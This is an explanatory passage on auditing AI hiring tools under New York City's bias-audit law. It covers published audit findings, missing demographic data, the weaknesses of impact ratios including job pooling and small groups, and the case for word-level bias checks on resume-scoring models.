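Early compliance was hard to judge. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) searched employers' websites and, according to Gerchick and colleagues, found 13 different audit reports. Of the 386 impact ratios in those reports, 96% were above 0.8. The small number of reports doesn't prove that employers broke the law, because employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools.

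Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

None of the impact ratios for sex alone was below 0.8. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio for a racial or ethnic group, or for a combination of race and sex, was below 0.8. The results for sex are mildly reassuring, but the published audits may not be representative. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools because of the law. An employer who receives a bad result can also stop using a tool instead of publishing the audit.

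The data behind the ratios were often poor. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so those audits contain no information about the tool. Other reports pooled results from several employers, and some employers appeared to have posted identical results. Auditors also disagreed about the comparison group, and over half of the audits included a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition.

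Missing demographic data are a bigger problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if everyone of unknown background belonged to one group. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45/120 and their impact ratio 0.75. If it selected all 20, the ratio would be about 1.08. When the reported ratio is 0.90, the true ratio could therefore be below or above 1.

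By this method, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one.

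Researchers can't yet use these audits to test whether word scores predict hiring gaps. The audits cover tools from only 22 identified vendors and don't list which embeddings the tools use. Even if the vendors disclosed them, a correlation across 22 tools would have to exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant, and the impact ratios for sex may vary too little to reveal a correlation.

### What impact ratios miss

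Even with complete data, a single selection can sharply change the impact ratio for a small group. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors avoid such erratic figures by omitting the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still explain the omission and give the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

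In large samples, a hiring tool can satisfy the four-fifths guideline even when chance could not plausibly explain the gap between men and women. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.82, which is above the guideline's threshold of 0.8.

Pooling different jobs can hide a gap completely. Here is an invented tool that two departments use:

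| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Administration | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 32 of 100 (32%) | 34 of 100 (34%) | 1.06 |

In each department, the tool selects women at half the rate of men. Women do slightly better overall only because most of them applied for the job with more openings. The New York rule allows auditors to pool jobs in this way. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits.

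Impact ratios also ignore qualifications. In the CareerBuilder results, the 38-place gap nearly disappeared when Chen and colleagues compared similar candidates, so an auditor who used only the raw ranks would have reported a large disadvantage for women.

### The case for word-level checks

Word-level checks avoid several of these difficulties. A developer can run them before any employer uses the tool, and they need no applicants, so missing demographic data don't matter. They can also point an engineer to a cause to fix, such as a penalty on the word "women's", which an impact ratio of 0.7 would not reveal.

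Amazon's engineers would have learned more from rating one resume twice, once with "women's chess club captain" and once with "chess club captain", than from a WEAT score. The difference in stars would measure the word's effect on the rating directly, so the engineers wouldn't have to assume that an association in the embedding affects the decision.

Testing individual words can still miss gender bias. Testing all 50,000 terms in all 500 of Amazon's models would take 25 million comparisons. A computer could run them, but a person would still have to decide which penalties were related to gender, and could easily overlook the name of a college or a verb like "captured". Small penalties can also add up. If each penalized word lowered a rating by 0.02 stars and women's resumes contained ten more such words than men's, women would be rated 0.2 stars lower on average, though no single word would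 look worth investigating. An auditor would find that gap only by comparing the ratings of whole resumes.
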